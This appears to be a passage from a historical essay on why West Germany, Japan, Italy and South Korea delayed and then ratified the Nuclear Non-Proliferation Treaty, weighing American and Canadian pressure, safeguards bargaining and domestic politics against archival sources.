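West German voters were less hostile to the treaty than Kiesinger suggested. In a March 1969 poll, 43 per cent supported it and 29 per cent opposed it. Even CDU and CSU supporters favoured it by 40 per cent to 30. Six days before the election, Brandt told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that a new government would sign and would not require the Soviet Union to ratify first.

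The SPD and the smaller Free Democrats won enough seats to govern together, and Brandt became chancellor on 21 October. The new government wanted a settlement with the Soviet bloc, a policy known as Ostpolitik, and signing the treaty was an early step. Brandt stopped making West Germany's signature conditional on Moscow renouncing its claim to intervene. Instead, his government pursued the issue in separate talks on renouncing force, which led to a treaty with Moscow in 1970.

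At the end of October a West German delegation went to Washington for three days of talks. It asked the Americans for little they had not already said, mainly a statement of commitment to European security for use in the Bundestag, the West German parliament. Rogers (1969), in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, assured the president that the proposed text "in no way adds" to existing commitments. The text repeated that the Charter gave Moscow no right to intervene and that NATO would defend West Germany. By then the Soviet Union had accepted the American plan for joint ratification. Nixon and the Soviet head of state, Nikolai Podgorny, signed their ratification papers on 24 November, to be deposited together the following March. West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November.

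It handed over a long note and a nineteen-point statement at the same time. IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), published by a lawyers' association opposed to nuclear arms, reproduces both. The government set out these positions, among others:

- NATO, or an equivalent system, would continue to ensure West Germany's security, and Resolution 255 would apply to it without restriction.
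- The treaty would not hamper European unification.
- Signing did not mean recognising communist East Germany as a state.
- Nobody could forbid peaceful nuclear work merely by alleging that it might serve to make weapons.
- If its supreme interests were in danger, West Germany would remain free to act in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter.
- West Germany would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had concluded a satisfactory inspection agreement.

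Most of these points recorded how Bonn understood the treaty and did not oblige other members to agree. Several restated concessions Washington or Moscow had already made. But the last point could be met only if other parties negotiated something new.

### How much did American pressure matter?

Scholars disagree about why West Germany gave way. The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy stresses coercion. According to Lanoszka's summary in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), he argues that American threats to abandon allies have kept them from acquiring nuclear weapons. West Germany is a central case, and the evidence includes a July 1968 conversation in which Rusk warned Strauß about the consequences of delay. Goroku accepts that there was coercion under Johnson but finds just as much reassurance.

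Lanoszka doubts that threats of this kind work well. If an ally wants nuclear weapons because it fears its protector will leave, threatening to leave should make it want them more. Lanoszka thinks allies of the United States judge its commitment mainly by the number of American troops on the ground, and that economic and technological dependence gives Washington better leverage. The German papers offer some support for this. The hardest concession for Washington to make was keeping troops in Europe while Congress was demanding cuts, and both Strauß and Hauber took the dependence on imported fuel seriously.

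The Wilson Center's account, based on documents contributed by the historian Andreas Lutsch, gives most weight to politics in Bonn. Kiesinger's coalition could not agree, so he put the decision off until after an election. This explanation fits the events of 1969 best. American policy stayed the same from February to November and Soviet terms barely changed, but West Germany signed within six weeks of a change of government. Kiesinger had not signed when Johnson pressed him, or later when Nixon held back.

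Domestic politics better explains when West Germany signed than why. Brandt and Hauber thought West Germany had to sign because it depended on the United States for protection and on foreign suppliers for fuel, and because Moscow would not improve relations otherwise. A conservative government would have faced the same situation, although nobody can say how long it would have held out. The coercion argument is also partly about an earlier question, whether West Germany would seek its own bomb. By early 1969 the defence minister, Gerhard Schröder, was telling the Americans that this was not an issue at all.

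### The safeguards bargain

West Germany ratified the treaty more than five years after signing it. Its companies worried that inspections would expose their commercial secrets, especially because IAEA inspectors might come from rival or communist countries. In 1967, the United States and Britain had offered to place their own civilian plants under IAEA safeguards, in response to the complaint that the treaty spared their industries. The West German government called this offer vital both when it signed and when it ratified.

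According to *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (Ruete, 1969), the United States had also assured the Euratom countries, in a secret note of November 1967, that it would consider the state of the talks between Euratom and the IAEA before it ratified the treaty. This did not guarantee that the talks would produce an agreement, so Bonn made its own ratification depend on one.

The first step was to settle what IAEA inspections under the treaty would involve. A committee open to all IAEA members worked on this from June 1970 to early 1971 and produced a model agreement, INFCIRC/153, which met many of the industrial countries' concerns. On routine visits, inspectors may go only to the "strategic points" endorsed in the treaty's preamble and may look at the relevant records. A state can refuse a particular inspector, and can insist that the IAEA examine especially sensitive design information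 on the state's premises. The agency must protect commercial secrets it learns. These rules reduced the risk of espionage a good deal, but they meant that routine inspectors would mostly see what a state had declared.

Next, the Euratom countries had to agree on what to ask for, and France, the only nuclear power among them, made this difficult. In 1968 Hauber had reported that France would discuss the substance of an agreement only after all five of its non-nuclear partners had signed, which gave Bonn another reason not to wait. Hauber thought that if the partners acted together, France would have no legal pretext for using its nuclear status to escape Euratom's own controls. Brandt had hurried to sign before a European summit in The Hague in December 1969 so that he could urge the other leaders to agree on a common position. Even so, the member governments did not authorize the European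 Commission to negotiate until September 1971. France stayed outside the resulting agreement, so its plants did not have to admit IAEA inspectors under it.

The negotiations themselves went faster, and the parties signed the agreement, INFCIRC/193, on 5 April 1973. Euratom would go on collecting the accounts and inspecting the plants, and would report to the IAEA. The IAEA would check Euratom's findings, much as an outside auditor tests the work of a company's internal auditors. Its inspectors would do this mainly by observing some of Euratom's inspections, but could make their own checks where observation was not enough. The IAEA's right to verify addressed the Soviet objection to allies inspecting one another, and the Euratom countries avoided a second system of inspection. Japan noticed how favourable these terms were and demanded equal treatment.

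Brandt's government sent parliament a ratification bill in 1973 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968*, 1973). The Bundestag approved it on 20 February 1974, but West Germany did not deposit its ratification for another fourteen months. The European Commission had wanted the Euratom members to deposit their ratifications together since 1968, and Italy was not ready until the spring of 1975, having tried for a time to use the new inspection agreement without ratifying the treaty.

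West Germany became a party on 2 May 1975 and made a declaration that day with six points instead of nineteen. The declaration referred back to the 1969 texts but no longer spelled out the points about East Germany, Resolution 255 or self-defence under Article 51. It still covered NATO, European unification and the nuclear industry, and it added a statement that inspections must not put West German firms at a disadvantage in international competition.

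## Why did Japan take until 1976 to ratify?

Japan was about two months behind West Germany in signing the treaty but thirteen months behind in ratifying it. The two countries had similar worries about American protection, imported fuel and industrial secrets. But Japan's governing party argued about the treaty for longer, and some of its members had heard, correctly, that President Nixon had told Japan it need not hurry.

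China's nuclear test in October 1964 made Japanese leaders think about a bomb of their own. In January 1965 the prime minister, Eisaku Sato, told President Johnson that if China had nuclear weapons, Japan should have them too. According to Lanoszka, Sato also told Rusk that Japan was still against nuclear weapons. In December 1966 the Foreign Ministry's disarmament office set out the case against a bomb, which Takeda summarises in *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime*, a guide to the ministry's declassified papers. The office argued that a Japanese bomb would signal distrust of American protection and so weaken the alliance. It also argued that Japan could not buy weapons, because only the United States might have supplied them, and it would refuse once it sponsored the treaty, whether or not Japan joined.

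### What Tokyo asked for

That same month, the Japanese Foreign Ministry's United Nations bureau listed Japan's demands in *Our Lobbying on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Draft)* (1966). Diplomats were to present two of them as indispensable and the rest as strong requests. If the Americans asked whether a request was a condition, the diplomats were to say no, but add that Japan would naturally look at the finished text before deciding whether to sign.

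| Japan's demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Allies may bring nuclear weapons into a non-nuclear state (indispensable) | The treaty does not mention it, so it stayed legal on the American reading |
| Non-nuclear states may consult nuclear powers about nuclear strategy (indispensable) | The same |
| Nuclear powers state their intention to disarm | Article VI, a duty to negotiate |
| Measures to protect non-nuclear states | Resolution 255, outside the treaty |
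| A first term of about five years | 25 years |
| Regular review meetings | One after five years, then every five years if a majority asks |
| No rules on peaceful nuclear explosions | Non-nuclear states may not make the devices |
| China and France join | Both stayed out until 1992 |
| Nuclear powers accept inspections (added in 1967) | Not required, but the United States and Britain offered their civilian plants |

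In October 1969 the Japanese Foreign Ministry's disarmament office assessed what Japan had achieved in the negotiations. Its paper, *How Our Claim was Incorporated into the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1969), concluded that the sponsors had accepted every Japanese argument except equal inspections. This was generous, because the officials left out the five-year term and their own notes recorded that Japan had failed to get an exemption for peaceful explosives. They also counted the amendment rule as a success, although Japan had opposed special rights for the nuclear powers and Article VIII gave them a veto. Japan got a veto too, as a member of the IAEA's board. Mexico, Sweden and others had pressed for several of the same changes, so Japan's lobbying was at most one cause of them. The ministry was trying to get the treaty signed and needed successes to show.

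### The two indispensable conditions

Both conditions were meant to keep the alliance with the United States intact. Japan wanted to remain free to let American forces bring nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency, and to discuss their possible use with Washington. Neither required a change to the treaty. The disarmament office had predicted in 1966 that the United States would protect these freedoms because NATO's members needed them too. Washington could therefore meet the demands Japan cared about most while conceding almost nothing.

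The first condition was much harder to defend at home. In December 1967 Sato told the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction, a policy recorded in the Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*. The third principle publicly ruled out what his diplomats had called indispensable a year earlier. Sato soon broke this principle in secret. Shortly before the United States agreed in 1969 to return Okinawa, which it had occupied since the war, Japan officially consented to American nuclear weapons there, according to The Japan Times' *Japan officially gave U.S. consent to bring nukes ahead of Okinawa reversion* (2017). The gap between the public principle and the private policy became an issue again in 1975, when conservatives asked for a looser reading of the principle while the party was deciding on ratification.

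### Shimoda's dissent and the signature

The most senior opponent in the diplomatic service was Takezo Shimoda, the ambassador in Washington and a former vice-minister. In July 1969 he sent Tokyo a cable, *Issues concerning the Signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (Opinion Statement)* (Shimoda 1969), advising it to wait. He had noticed that Nixon's officials cared less about the treaty than Johnson's had, and concluded that neither relations with Washington nor the Okinawa talks required a quick signature. Takeda describes this as a proposal to use the signature as a bargaining chip over Okinawa, but Shimoda wrote more explicitly about leverage over Moscow. He thought that the Soviet Union had let Japan into the Geneva disarmament committee because Japan had not signed, and that it would pay less attention to Japan once it had. He had in mind the Northern Territories, islands that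 the Soviet Union held and Japan claimed.

Shimoda said he did not want a Japanese bomb. He wanted Japan and West Germany to stay outside the treaty so that their potential to build one would push the nuclear powers to disarm. A colleague who headed the Japanese delegation in talks with West Germany in 1969 went further, saying Japan might make nuclear weapons if a threat arose on the Korean peninsula, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan discussed with W. Germany in 1969 possibility of going nuclear*.

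The ministry went ahead mainly because it wanted to sign before the treaty took effect, while Japan could still put off ratifying. The governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) agreed on condition that Japan would carefully review the treaty again before ratifying. When Japan signed on 3 February 1970, the government said it would watch disarmament, the security of non-nuclear states and equal treatment in peaceful nuclear work. On equal treatment, it said that Japan's inspection terms must not be substantially worse than those of other members, above all the Euratom countries.

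### Inspection on Euratom's terms

Japan planned to build many power reactors and fuel plants in the 1970s, and its companies had worried about inspections since 1967. Almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA inspection through its agreements with suppliers, so Japan mostly feared being inspected more strictly than its European competitors. An industry committee wanted inspectors to be impartial and to apply the same standards everywhere. At a meeting of experts in Tokyo in November 1967, the Americans praised the flexibility of IAEA inspections, but the Japanese thought it unfair because inspectors could look at more in one country than in another. In March 1968 the Japanese told West German visitors that Euratom's checks were laxer than the IAEA's, which the Germans denied.

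Japan wanted to see the terms of its safeguards agreement before ratifying the treaty, but formal talks with the IAEA would have started the treaty's eighteen-month deadline for concluding one. From 1972 it therefore held "preliminary" talks, which the IAEA agreed did not count as the talks the treaty required. The government explained this in *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, an internal paper of January 1975 in the Wilson Center's collection of Japanese documents.

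In November 1973, seven months after Euratom concluded its agreement, the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same method and with the same amount of work as it would Euratom. In return, Japan promised to build a national system to account for its nuclear material and to carry out its own inspections, as Euratom did.

The concession also made it harder for Japan to keep delaying ratification. As the talks neared their end, the IAEA's chief negotiator, David Fischer, warned that Japan would face substantial consequences if it accepted these terms and then failed to ratify. The American representative in Vienna said the agency was holding back objections from its own safeguards department, and predicted harsh criticism in Congress if Japan delayed.

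### Nixon's advice

The State Department's *Memorandum for the President's File* (1972) records Sato's meeting with Nixon at San Clemente, California, on 7 January 1972, shortly before Nixon's visit to China. Sato asked whether Japan should move quickly to ratify. Nixon answered that each nation had to decide for itself and that the United States was not pressing Japan. He then said that "Japan might take its time, and thus keep any potential enemy concerned", and asked Sato to forget the remark. Sato turned to his ambassador, Nobuhiko Ushiba, who confirmed that inspection was the only thing holding up ratification. Nixon returned to his point, saying that Japan would be stronger if possible opponents had cause to worry and that it should not tell them exactly what it would not do. Sato replied that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons.

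The State Department was meanwhile trying to give Japan the opposite message. Before Kissinger visited Tokyo in June 1972, U. Alexis Johnson, the department's under secretary for political affairs, asked him to confirm that Washington still wanted Japan to ratify. In his *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, he explained that the Japanese government and public seemed unsure of this. Kissinger did not do so. O'Mahoney (2020), in *The smiling Buddha effect*, quotes him telling Nixon afterwards that he had "sort of mumbled around" when the American ambassador was present. In private he had told Sato and the foreign minister, Takeo Fukuda, that Nixon's words at San Clemente were American policy. In February 1973 he repeated this to Sato, who had left office by then, and advised him to ignore what anyone else said.

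O'Mahoney concludes that Nixon was encouraging Japan to let China think Japan might build a bomb. Uncertainty about Japan's plans was useful to Nixon even if Japan never built one. The record supports O'Mahoney's reading but does not show that Nixon wanted Japan to have a bomb. In his report on the June trip, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger wrote that he had told Japanese leaders it was not American policy that Japan should develop nuclear weapons.

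The advice probably did not delay ratification in 1972, because Japan had not yet started its talks with the IAEA. It hurt ratification later, once inspection was no longer a good reason to wait. In March 1974 a Japanese diplomat told the Americans that opponents in the cabinet were claiming that Washington had lost its enthusiasm for the treaty. In September Masahiro Nishibori, Japan's disarmament ambassador, said politicians had heard that Nixon had told Sato it would be better not to ratify, and were using this as their main argument because nobody in Washington had denied it.

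Open American pressure risked delaying ratification. In the summer of 1973, American officials proposed that a joint statement by Nixon and the new prime minister, Kakuei Tanaka, mention Japan's intention to ratify. According to The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008), the Japanese had the clause removed. They said it would make early ratification harder, because the LDP was divided and the government would seem to have given in to the United States.

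### India's test and the fuel question

India's nuclear test in May 1974 at first helped the treaty's opponents. The next month Tanaka said publicly that ratification was "under serious reconsideration". Yoshiro Kawashima, who ran Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center, told the Americans that two months earlier no politician would have openly argued for keeping the nuclear option, but that people on the right of the LDP were now doing so routinely.

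Supporters of ratification had been warning that Japan might lose its supply of nuclear fuel if it stayed out of the treaty. In June the United States announced plans to sell reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified. Kinji Moriyama, the minister in charge of science and technology, immediately cited the American offers as proof that Japan would keep its fuel supply even if it didn't ratify. His argument lost force when the United States demanded inspections of all nuclear facilities in both countries and the sales stalled. By July 1975 the American embassy thought that Japan's doubts had largely gone.

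Japan's nuclear industry had changed its mind by 1974. The Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974), a table drawn up that August, lists the industry among the supporters of ratification because it wanted secure fuel and foreign cooperation. It also says that inspections under the treaty would be simpler than the existing ones and would protect secrets better. The main technical critic it names is Professor Reikichi Nozawa, who still feared leaks and saw no danger to the fuel supply.

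Nozawa had a point about the fuel. Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, and since 1971 the contracts had allowed Washington to stop deliveries that conflicted with American obligations under the treaty. The ministry presented this as a reason to join. But the treaty required only that exported material be under inspection, and Japan's already was. The greater risk was that suppliers would demand more than inspection in future. After India's nuclear test, the United States and Canada began to favour treaty members in nuclear trade, and in November 1975 the main exporting countries met in London to coordinate their rules. Japanese companies took this as a sign that countries outside the treaty would find it harder to buy nuclear supplies.

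### Reversing the signal

Nishibori had told the Americans that, to undo the damage, it would be "crucial" for President Gerald Ford, who succeeded Nixon in August 1974, to tell Tanaka, even in a low-key way, that he hoped Japan would ratify. For Ford's visit to Tokyo in November, Kissinger, now secretary of state, prepared a talking point welcoming Japan's intention to ratify, but he advised against heavy pressure. Even Sato urged Japan to ratify in his Nobel Peace Prize address that December, according to Rodman's White House memo, *Sato's Nobel Speech*.

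The doubts continued, and in February 1975 American diplomats heard that Yasuhiro Nakasone, the LDP's secretary-general, was citing Kissinger's past comments as a sign of American indifference. On 24 February Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, formally told the Japanese ambassador that the United States wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible. He added that membership would strengthen Japan's voice with supplier countries. In September Kissinger told the Japanese government that membership would also simplify American nuclear exports to Japan.

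The message that the United States wanted early ratification was slow to reach the LDP. In mid-April 1975, one party leader asked whether Kissinger really wanted it, and another had heard that it was a low American priority. The LDP leadership still let the treaty go to the Diet that month, so it cannot have been waiting to be certain of the American position.

### Miki and his party

Takeo Miki became prime minister in December 1974. As foreign minister in 1967 he had presented many of Japan's demands to the Americans himself, and in January 1975 he announced that he would ratify. The Foreign Ministry had already prepared the case for ratification. It now used India's nuclear test as an argument for the treaty and pointed out that Japan could withdraw under Article X if it ever needed a bomb.

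Miki had many rivals in the party, and much of what they wanted had little to do with the treaty. Officials repeatedly visited the Seirankai, a group of right-wing LDP members, and found them more concerned about how the non-nuclear principles limited Japan's defence than about the treaty. Nakasone wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to attack non-nuclear states. Nonaligned countries were proposing a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, but the ministry could not support it because Japan relied on the American threat to use them in its defence.

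Party leaders also wanted the United States to restate its commitment to defend Japan. In February the Foreign Ministry had worried that asking for this would make ratification look like the result of American pressure. But in April the foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, went to Washington and agreed the wording of three points on security with Kissinger. The ministry's *NPT Issue* (1975) records that he briefed LDP leaders on 14 April and asked them to pretend that the discussion had been entirely oral. Kiichi Arita, the chairman of the party's security commission, said that Miki had promised him a joint statement with Ford on the alliance as the basis for settling the party's position. The next day, according to the ministry's *The NPT Issue (Views of LDP leaders)* (1975), the LDP's policy chief was shown the three points and promised to seek the party's approval within a week.

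These exchanges suggest that reassurance did more than pressure to win over the party leadership. Lanoszka notes that the Ford administration did not push Japan as hard as it could have. O'Mahoney, however, calls American leverage crucial to the decision, although he accepts that Japan's main concern was its energy supply. He is persuasive about fuel, since tighter supply rules gave Miki's side an argument that industry believed. The diplomatic messages of 1974 and 1975 are weaker evidence of leverage, because they were largely needed to undo what Nixon and Kissinger had said.

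Japan probably would not have ratified without equal inspection terms, and the wait for them explains most of the delay up to November 1973, but not the two and a half years after that. During his last year in office, Tanaka had the agreement in principle, and Japan was just as dependent on American fuel, yet he did not ratify. Miki committed to ratification within two months of taking over, then needed almost a year and a half to get the treaty through.

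The government submitted the treaty to the Diet on 25 April 1975, but opposition within the LDP forced the government to carry it over to a later session. When the Diet took it up again in March 1976, officials were still visiting LDP members of the upper house one by one. Nuclear fuel was one of the main subjects of the debate. A government representative told the lower house's foreign affairs committee that suppliers had become stricter with countries outside the treaty since India's nuclear test, and that Japan's nuclear power industry would suffer if it did not ratify. The lower house approved the treaty in April and the upper house in May, while a bribery scandal involving the American aircraft maker Lockheed held most of the Diet's attention. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976.

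## How did suppliers press Italy and South Korea to ratify in 1975?

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 encouraged the treaty's opponents in Rome, as it had in Tokyo. It also changed policy in Canada and the United States, which had unintentionally helped India build the device. Canada had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which that type of reactor needs. By early 1975 both were warning Italy that its nuclear trade might suffer if it did not ratify, and Canada was giving South Korea the same warning. Italy and South Korea became parties that spring.

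### Washington changes its mind

The United States first played down India's nuclear test. The next day, Kissinger (1974) wrote that organising a worldwide protest would be "highly unwise" because it would antagonise India for nothing and hardly affect other countries' programmes. But on 23 May, five days after the test, he ordered a full policy review in *National Security Study Memorandum 202* (Kissinger, 1974), usually called NSSM 202. Officials had until 12 June to say, among other things, whether the United States should press more states to join the treaty, and how hard. Nixon had ruled out such pressure in 1969.

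The draft study is dated 21 June. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee*, the treaty then had 83 parties, and another 23 states had signed without ratifying. Even before the test, American officials had thought it vital that the most important of these ratify before the treaty's first review conference in May 1975. The test gave opponents in Japan and Italy a new argument, and the study warned that as many as ten more states might acquire nuclear weapons or conduct "peaceful" explosions. It proposed approaching Italy, Japan, Spain, South Africa and Switzerland about ratification, but not South Korea.

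Kissinger discussed the problem with his staff on 12 July. The two main advocates of a stronger policy were Fred Iklé, director of the US arms control agency, and Winston Lord, head of policy planning at the State Department. In the State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*, Kissinger says he is willing to assume that the spread of nuclear weapons is probably inevitable and wants to know how to slow it down. Iklé hoped to gain ten to fifteen years. Another official thought American leverage would last about that long, because a country like Egypt could not yet run an American reactor without American fuel and technical help.

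They met again in August. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that the transcript is dated 2 August, although O'Mahoney gives 8 August. When Lord called the treaty central to the new policy, Kissinger asked why. Lord answered that it was the main worldwide instrument the United States already had, that it gave export controls a legal basis, and that it banned peaceful nuclear explosions. Iklé added that ratifying would make it harder for some governments to choose the bomb later. Kissinger still doubted that the United States could get anyone to ratify. Iklé proposed concentrating on Japan and Italy, which were close to a decision and might be persuaded if nuclear supplies depended on membership. He answered "Primarily Italy" when asked whether the plan was to get existing signatories to ratify.

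Kissinger did not want the United States charging around the world "like Don Quixote", but he agreed to try working with other suppliers. In his *Memorandum From the Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries Committee*, later sent to President Ford, Ingersoll recommended supporting West Germany, Britain and others in telling Italy that its ratification affected nuclear supplies to the whole European Community. He also recommended giving treaty members preference in fuel and technology, and possibly in credit.

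O'Mahoney attributes this reversal to India's test. Nixon's resignation in August must have made it easier, but the review began while he was still in office.

### Three levers on Italy

Italy had little technical reason to wait after Euratom concluded its safeguards agreement with the IAEA in April 1973, but India's nuclear test reopened the political argument over ratification. Articles by Roberto Gaja, the most senior official in the foreign ministry, and Achille Albonetti, a nuclear weapons expert, helped set off a row in the Italian press that lasted for weeks. An essay collection published at the time included a call for an Italian bomb. Roberto Ducci, the ministry's director of political affairs, said the test had made it harder to put the treaty to parliament. West German diplomats heard the first hint that Italy might try to avoid submitting it at all.

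The Americans first pressed Italy over its supply of enriched uranium. In May 1974 Ducci saw no sign that delaying ratification would affect American deliveries, and noted that the United States supplied countries outside the treaty. American diplomats tried to undermine this confidence without threatening Italy outright. In December the embassy in Rome advised against doing anything to preserve Italy's "sense of surety" about its supplies. When Ducci argued in February 1975 that Italy would face fewer inspections outside the treaty, Iklé told him that non-members might be increasingly at a disadvantage.

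The second source of pressure was credit. Oil had become scarce and expensive after the embargo of October 1973, and Italy wanted more nuclear power. In late 1974 Arnaldo Angelini, the president of the state electricity company Enel, asked American officials, including President Ford, to help finance an expansion that included four nuclear plants. The money would come from the Export-Import Bank, a US government bank that finances American exports. The State Department recommended that Kissinger tell the Italians that ratification would help remove legal and political obstacles.

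Iklé was blunter in January 1975. He told an Italian diplomat, Eric Da Rin, that if Italy did not ratify, Congress would assert itself, and both credit and nuclear cooperation might suffer. Da Rin complained that everyone was pressing Italy, though neither superpower had protested about India. Iklé replied that India would now have trouble getting credit from Congress too. By pointing to Congress, he could warn Italy without saying that the administration would refuse credit.

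When Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, visited Rome in March 1975, Italy wanted a contract for Canadian natural uranium. The Canadians promised only that they would seriously consider the request once Italy had ratified both the treaty and the safeguards agreement. Trudeau explained that Canada had become sensitive about safeguards after its experience with India.

### The attempt to get the inspections without the treaty

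Over the winter, Italy had looked for a way to secure its fuel without joining the treaty. The new Euratom agreement would provide the safeguards that nuclear exports required, but under Article 25(b) it would stay in force only while the states concerned were parties to the treaty. Italy asked for a waiver, which would have let it meet its suppliers' inspection requirements without renouncing nuclear weapons under the treaty.

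The Americans and Italy's European partners understood that the waiver would create a loophole. Italy was refused the waiver and told that the agreement would not take effect until every state concerned, including Italy, had joined the treaty. This made Italy responsible for holding up its partners.

John Volpe, the American ambassador in Rome, thought the pressure had not changed the minds of Gaja and Ducci, officials who opposed the treaty, but was working on their political superiors. These superiors had paid little attention to the issue before, but now saw that further delay would harm Italy. The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy ratified on 2 May.

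Aldo Moro, the prime minister, told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that the Western countries supplying its uranium had "unmistakably conditioned" deliveries on ratification. Mariano Rumor, the foreign minister, also linked the decision to Italy's need for a secure long-term supply of fuel. The request for a waiver supports their account, although politicians may find it convenient to blame foreigners for a contested decision. Italy was willing to accept the inspections and tried to avoid only the treaty, which suggests that it wanted the fuel. Moro's wording fits Canada better than the United States, which had hinted at a condition but never quite stated one. The approaching review conference may also help explain why Italy acted that spring.

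Some American officials and later historians have also attributed the West German, Belgian and Dutch ratifications, on the same day as Italy's, to American encouragement. These ratifications are weak evidence that pressure after India's test worked, because the West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before the test. O'Mahoney finds that the main American strategy paper mentioned those two countries only as partners in persuading Italy. The draft study of June 1974 did suggest asking the West Germans, Dutch and Belgians to go ahead without Italy, but none of them did. Pressure on Italy probably affected when the three countries ratified, because they were waiting for Italy, but not whether they ratified.

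### South Korea's reactor deal

South Korea had justified its delay by pointing out that China and North Korea were still outside the treaty. President Park Chung-hee also had a secret nuclear weapons programme, which he had started because he doubted that American protection would last. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) gives the fullest account of his decision to ratify, drawing on Korean, Canadian and American archives.

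From 1973 South Korea was negotiating to buy a CANDU power reactor and an NRX research reactor from Canada. India had produced its plutonium in a reactor of the NRX type. Both reactors use heavy water and run on natural uranium, which many countries sold, whereas South Korea's American-designed plant needed enriched fuel from the United States. Heavy-water reactors are also better suited to a weapons programme. Operators can refuel a CANDU while it is running, which makes it harder for inspectors to keep track of the plutonium in its used fuel.

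Canada had shown little interest in the treaty. When its ambassador asked about ratification in August 1973, South Korea's acting foreign minister said the National Assembly had been busy with other matters, and Canada did not insist. By early May 1974 the two governments had almost finished the nuclear cooperation agreement they needed for the sale. After India's nuclear test, Canada demanded stricter controls on plutonium, and in November a policy review advised the Canadian cabinet to consider ending the talks.

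Two days after that review went to the cabinet, the South Korean foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, was in Ottawa. He told Allan MacEachen, Canada's secretary of state for external affairs, that he "might" ask his government to ratify if the CANDU sale depended on it. On 12 December the Canadian cabinet still did not require ratification, partly because it feared losing the sale to the United States. A week later it made ratification a condition of the sale, knowing from Kim's remark that South Korea might accept.

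| Date | Canada and South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 December 1974 | Canada's cabinet makes the CANDU sale conditional on ratification | |
| 6 January 1975 | MacEachen writes to Kim about the sale and the treaty | |
| 20 January | Canada's ambassador warns that Ottawa will reconsider the sale if South Korea refuses to ratify | |
| 23–24 January | South Korean ministers agree to recommend ratification | The State Department tells Canada that it has not made ratification a condition of any dealings with Seoul |
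| February | The prime minister approves the recommendation | |
| 26 February | A Canadian diplomat reports that Park has decided to ratify | The US ambassador urges ratification, as part of an appeal to many countries |
| 4 March | | Kissinger instructs the embassy to press for ratification |
| 7 March | Park formally approves sending the treaty to the National Assembly | Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduces a resolution to delay a reactor loan |
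| 19 March | The National Assembly approves the treaty | |
| 23 April | South Korea deposits its ratification in Washington | |

Accounts of the January letter differ. O'Mahoney, following the historian Lyong Choi, says it already made the sale conditional, while Jang describes it as an inquiry and dates the ultimatum to 20 January. Either way, Canada had set its terms more than a month before Kissinger's instruction.

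### Was American pressure decisive?

Many scholars have credited the United States with South Korea's ratification. Lanoszka writes that it "strong-armed" South Korea into ratifying, and the Korea Economic Institute (2026) still attributes South Korea's entry to American leverage over technical cooperation. A common argument relies on the Senate resolution, which called for delaying an Export-Import Bank loan for South Korea's second American reactor. The National Assembly approved the treaty twelve days after Stevenson introduced the resolution.

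The dates do not fit that version. Congress had not passed the resolution, and Park had probably made his decision before it existed. When the Senate began work on 7 March, it was already late evening in Seoul, and Park's officials had told the Canadians of his decision nine days earlier. Kissinger's instruction of 4 March also came too late to explain Park's decision, and Jang found no record of the American ambassador meeting Park between 4 and 7 March.

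O'Mahoney's case for Canada is much stronger. Within three days of the Canadian ultimatum, South Korean ministers took up a treaty that had gone unratified for more than six years. In mid-January South Korean diplomats in Vienna suddenly began asking about safeguards under the treaty, a subject that had drawn "little more than blank stare", according to the American ambassador to the IAEA. Canadian diplomats in Seoul believed that their pressure was the main reason for the decision. MacEachen later took credit for it in parliament, although by then he had an interest in showing that Canada's new policy worked.

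Canada's ultimatum forced South Korea's decision, but the reactors were probably not the only reason for it. Although the ministers wanted both reactors, they advised ratifying whether or not the purchase went ahead. The foreign ministry feared that refusing would make other countries suspicious of South Korea's nuclear plans.

The United States may still have had some indirect influence. Choi argues that the South Korean government thought American concerns lay behind MacEachen's letter. Iklé had told Kissinger in July 1974 that American statements would affect Canada's decision about selling to South Korea. But in early January 1975 the American embassy in Ottawa did not know that Canada had made ratification a condition of the sale, so the United States was hardly directing Canadian policy.

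American pressure may also have sped up the last steps. In late February the Canadians expected the South Korean cabinet to approve ratification in April, but Park sent the treaty to a special session of the National Assembly in March. On 7 March the State Department told its embassy that the loan did not depend on ratification, but that a South Korean statement that it would ratify soon would help with Congress. The next day South Korea's vice foreign minister agreed that the bank and the Senate committee should be told of the ratification plan.

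O'Mahoney suggests that Canada could be blunter than the United States because it had fewer alliance interests at stake. American officials worried that confronting Park openly about his weapons programme would unsettle the alliance and the region. Canada mainly risked losing a sale, and it was the only country offering the kind of power reactor Park wanted.

But Canada did not apply the condition everywhere. It signed a nuclear agreement with South Korea in January 1976, on very strict terms. A few days later it concluded a looser one with Argentina, which had not signed the treaty. South Korea got its CANDU deal but not the NRX, and Park's weapons programme continued until December 1976.

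## Did refusing nuclear trade to outsiders bring more states in?

Canada could sell a reactor to Argentina, which had not signed the treaty, because Article III required inspections only of the nuclear material involved in a sale to an outsider. Members had to accept full-scope safeguards, which meant inspections of all their peaceful nuclear material.

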